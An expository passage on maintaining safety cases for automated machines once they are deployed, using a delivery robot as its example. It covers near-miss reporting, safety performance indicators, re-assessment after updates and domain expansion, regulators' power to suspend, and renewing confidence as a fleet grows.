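Once a machine is in service, its operator can check the claims in its safety case against what happens. Regulators need some of the same information. American driverless-car companies have to report crashes, but that duty doesn't cover a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Near misses therefore need a separate reporting duty. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, companies can be prosecuted for withholding or falsifying safety information, and government inspectors can investigate incidents without having to assign blame.

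Because crashes reveal problems late, UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. For the delivery robot, a useful indicator is how often the monitor holds the robot back after the main detector has found the road clear. Suppose the fleet makes 1,000 crossings a day with a vehicle approaching. If the detector misses one vehicle in 10,000, the monitor should step in about once every ten days. At that rate, there is only about a 3% chance of it stepping in three or more times in a week, so the developer should investigate if this happens, even if nobody has been hurt. This indicator can't reveal vehicles that both sensors miss. To find those, the company would have to review video or collect complaints from drivers who had to brake.

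A failed indicator is a new defeater and reopens the safety case. A large fleet may produce many defeaters at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends ranking defeaters systematically so that developers deal with the most significant first.

The structure of the case also helps after a software update, because it shows which claims depend on which parts. If the developer replaces the robot's detector, the proof about crossing time still holds, but the claims about missed vehicles and independence need new evidence. Old test miles are weaker evidence after such a change, though the developer can run the new detector on the 30,000 recordings overnight. If engineers test every version this way and keep the ones that score best, they gradually fit the detector to those recordings. An assessor should therefore hold some recordings that the developer has never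 seen.

Widening the operating domain requires a similar review. If the company wants to use the robot on streets where vehicles reach 50 miles per hour, the detector has to find them at about 125 metres. An engineer can redo the proof in minutes, but the existing recordings contain no evidence about vehicles at that distance. The company could first run the detector on the new streets while a person decides when to cross, then let a few robots cross by themselves, and then add more. It should set the threshold for each step in advance, including the result that would make it return to the previous step. Otherwise, a company that has already announced its expansion will be tempted to explain away poor results.

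Somebody also needs the power to stop the machines when a claim fails, as California did with Waymo on freeways. Under the British Act, ministers can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A safety case can make suspension more precise. If the speed survey turns out to be wrong for one street, the robots can avoid that street. If the independence claim fails, the whole fleet has to stop or cross under supervision, because every robot relies on that claim. The company should have to resolve the doubt that caused the suspension before resuming, since a few weeks without incident would be little evidence that a rare fault had gone.

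### Renewing the guarantee

The conditions that a guarantee assumes change even if nobody updates the system or widens its domain. Brakes and sensors wear, roadworks move traffic onto a quiet street, and drivers who learn that delivery robots always wait may stop slowing down for them.

The fleet may also grow. If one crossing in a million is dangerous, a fleet that makes 1,000 crossings a day with a vehicle approaching would have a dangerous one about every three years. A fleet that makes 100,000 would have one every ten days. A town that accepted the small fleet might reasonably refuse the large one, even though the claimed rate is the same.

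Airliner certification already renews confidence in stages as the fleet grows. For conventional systems, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, a period without failures supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. A failure-free test of 10,000 hours can therefore justify 100,000 hours of service in the first year. They warn that this may not apply to systems with learned components, because the calculation depends on strong confidence before the test begins.
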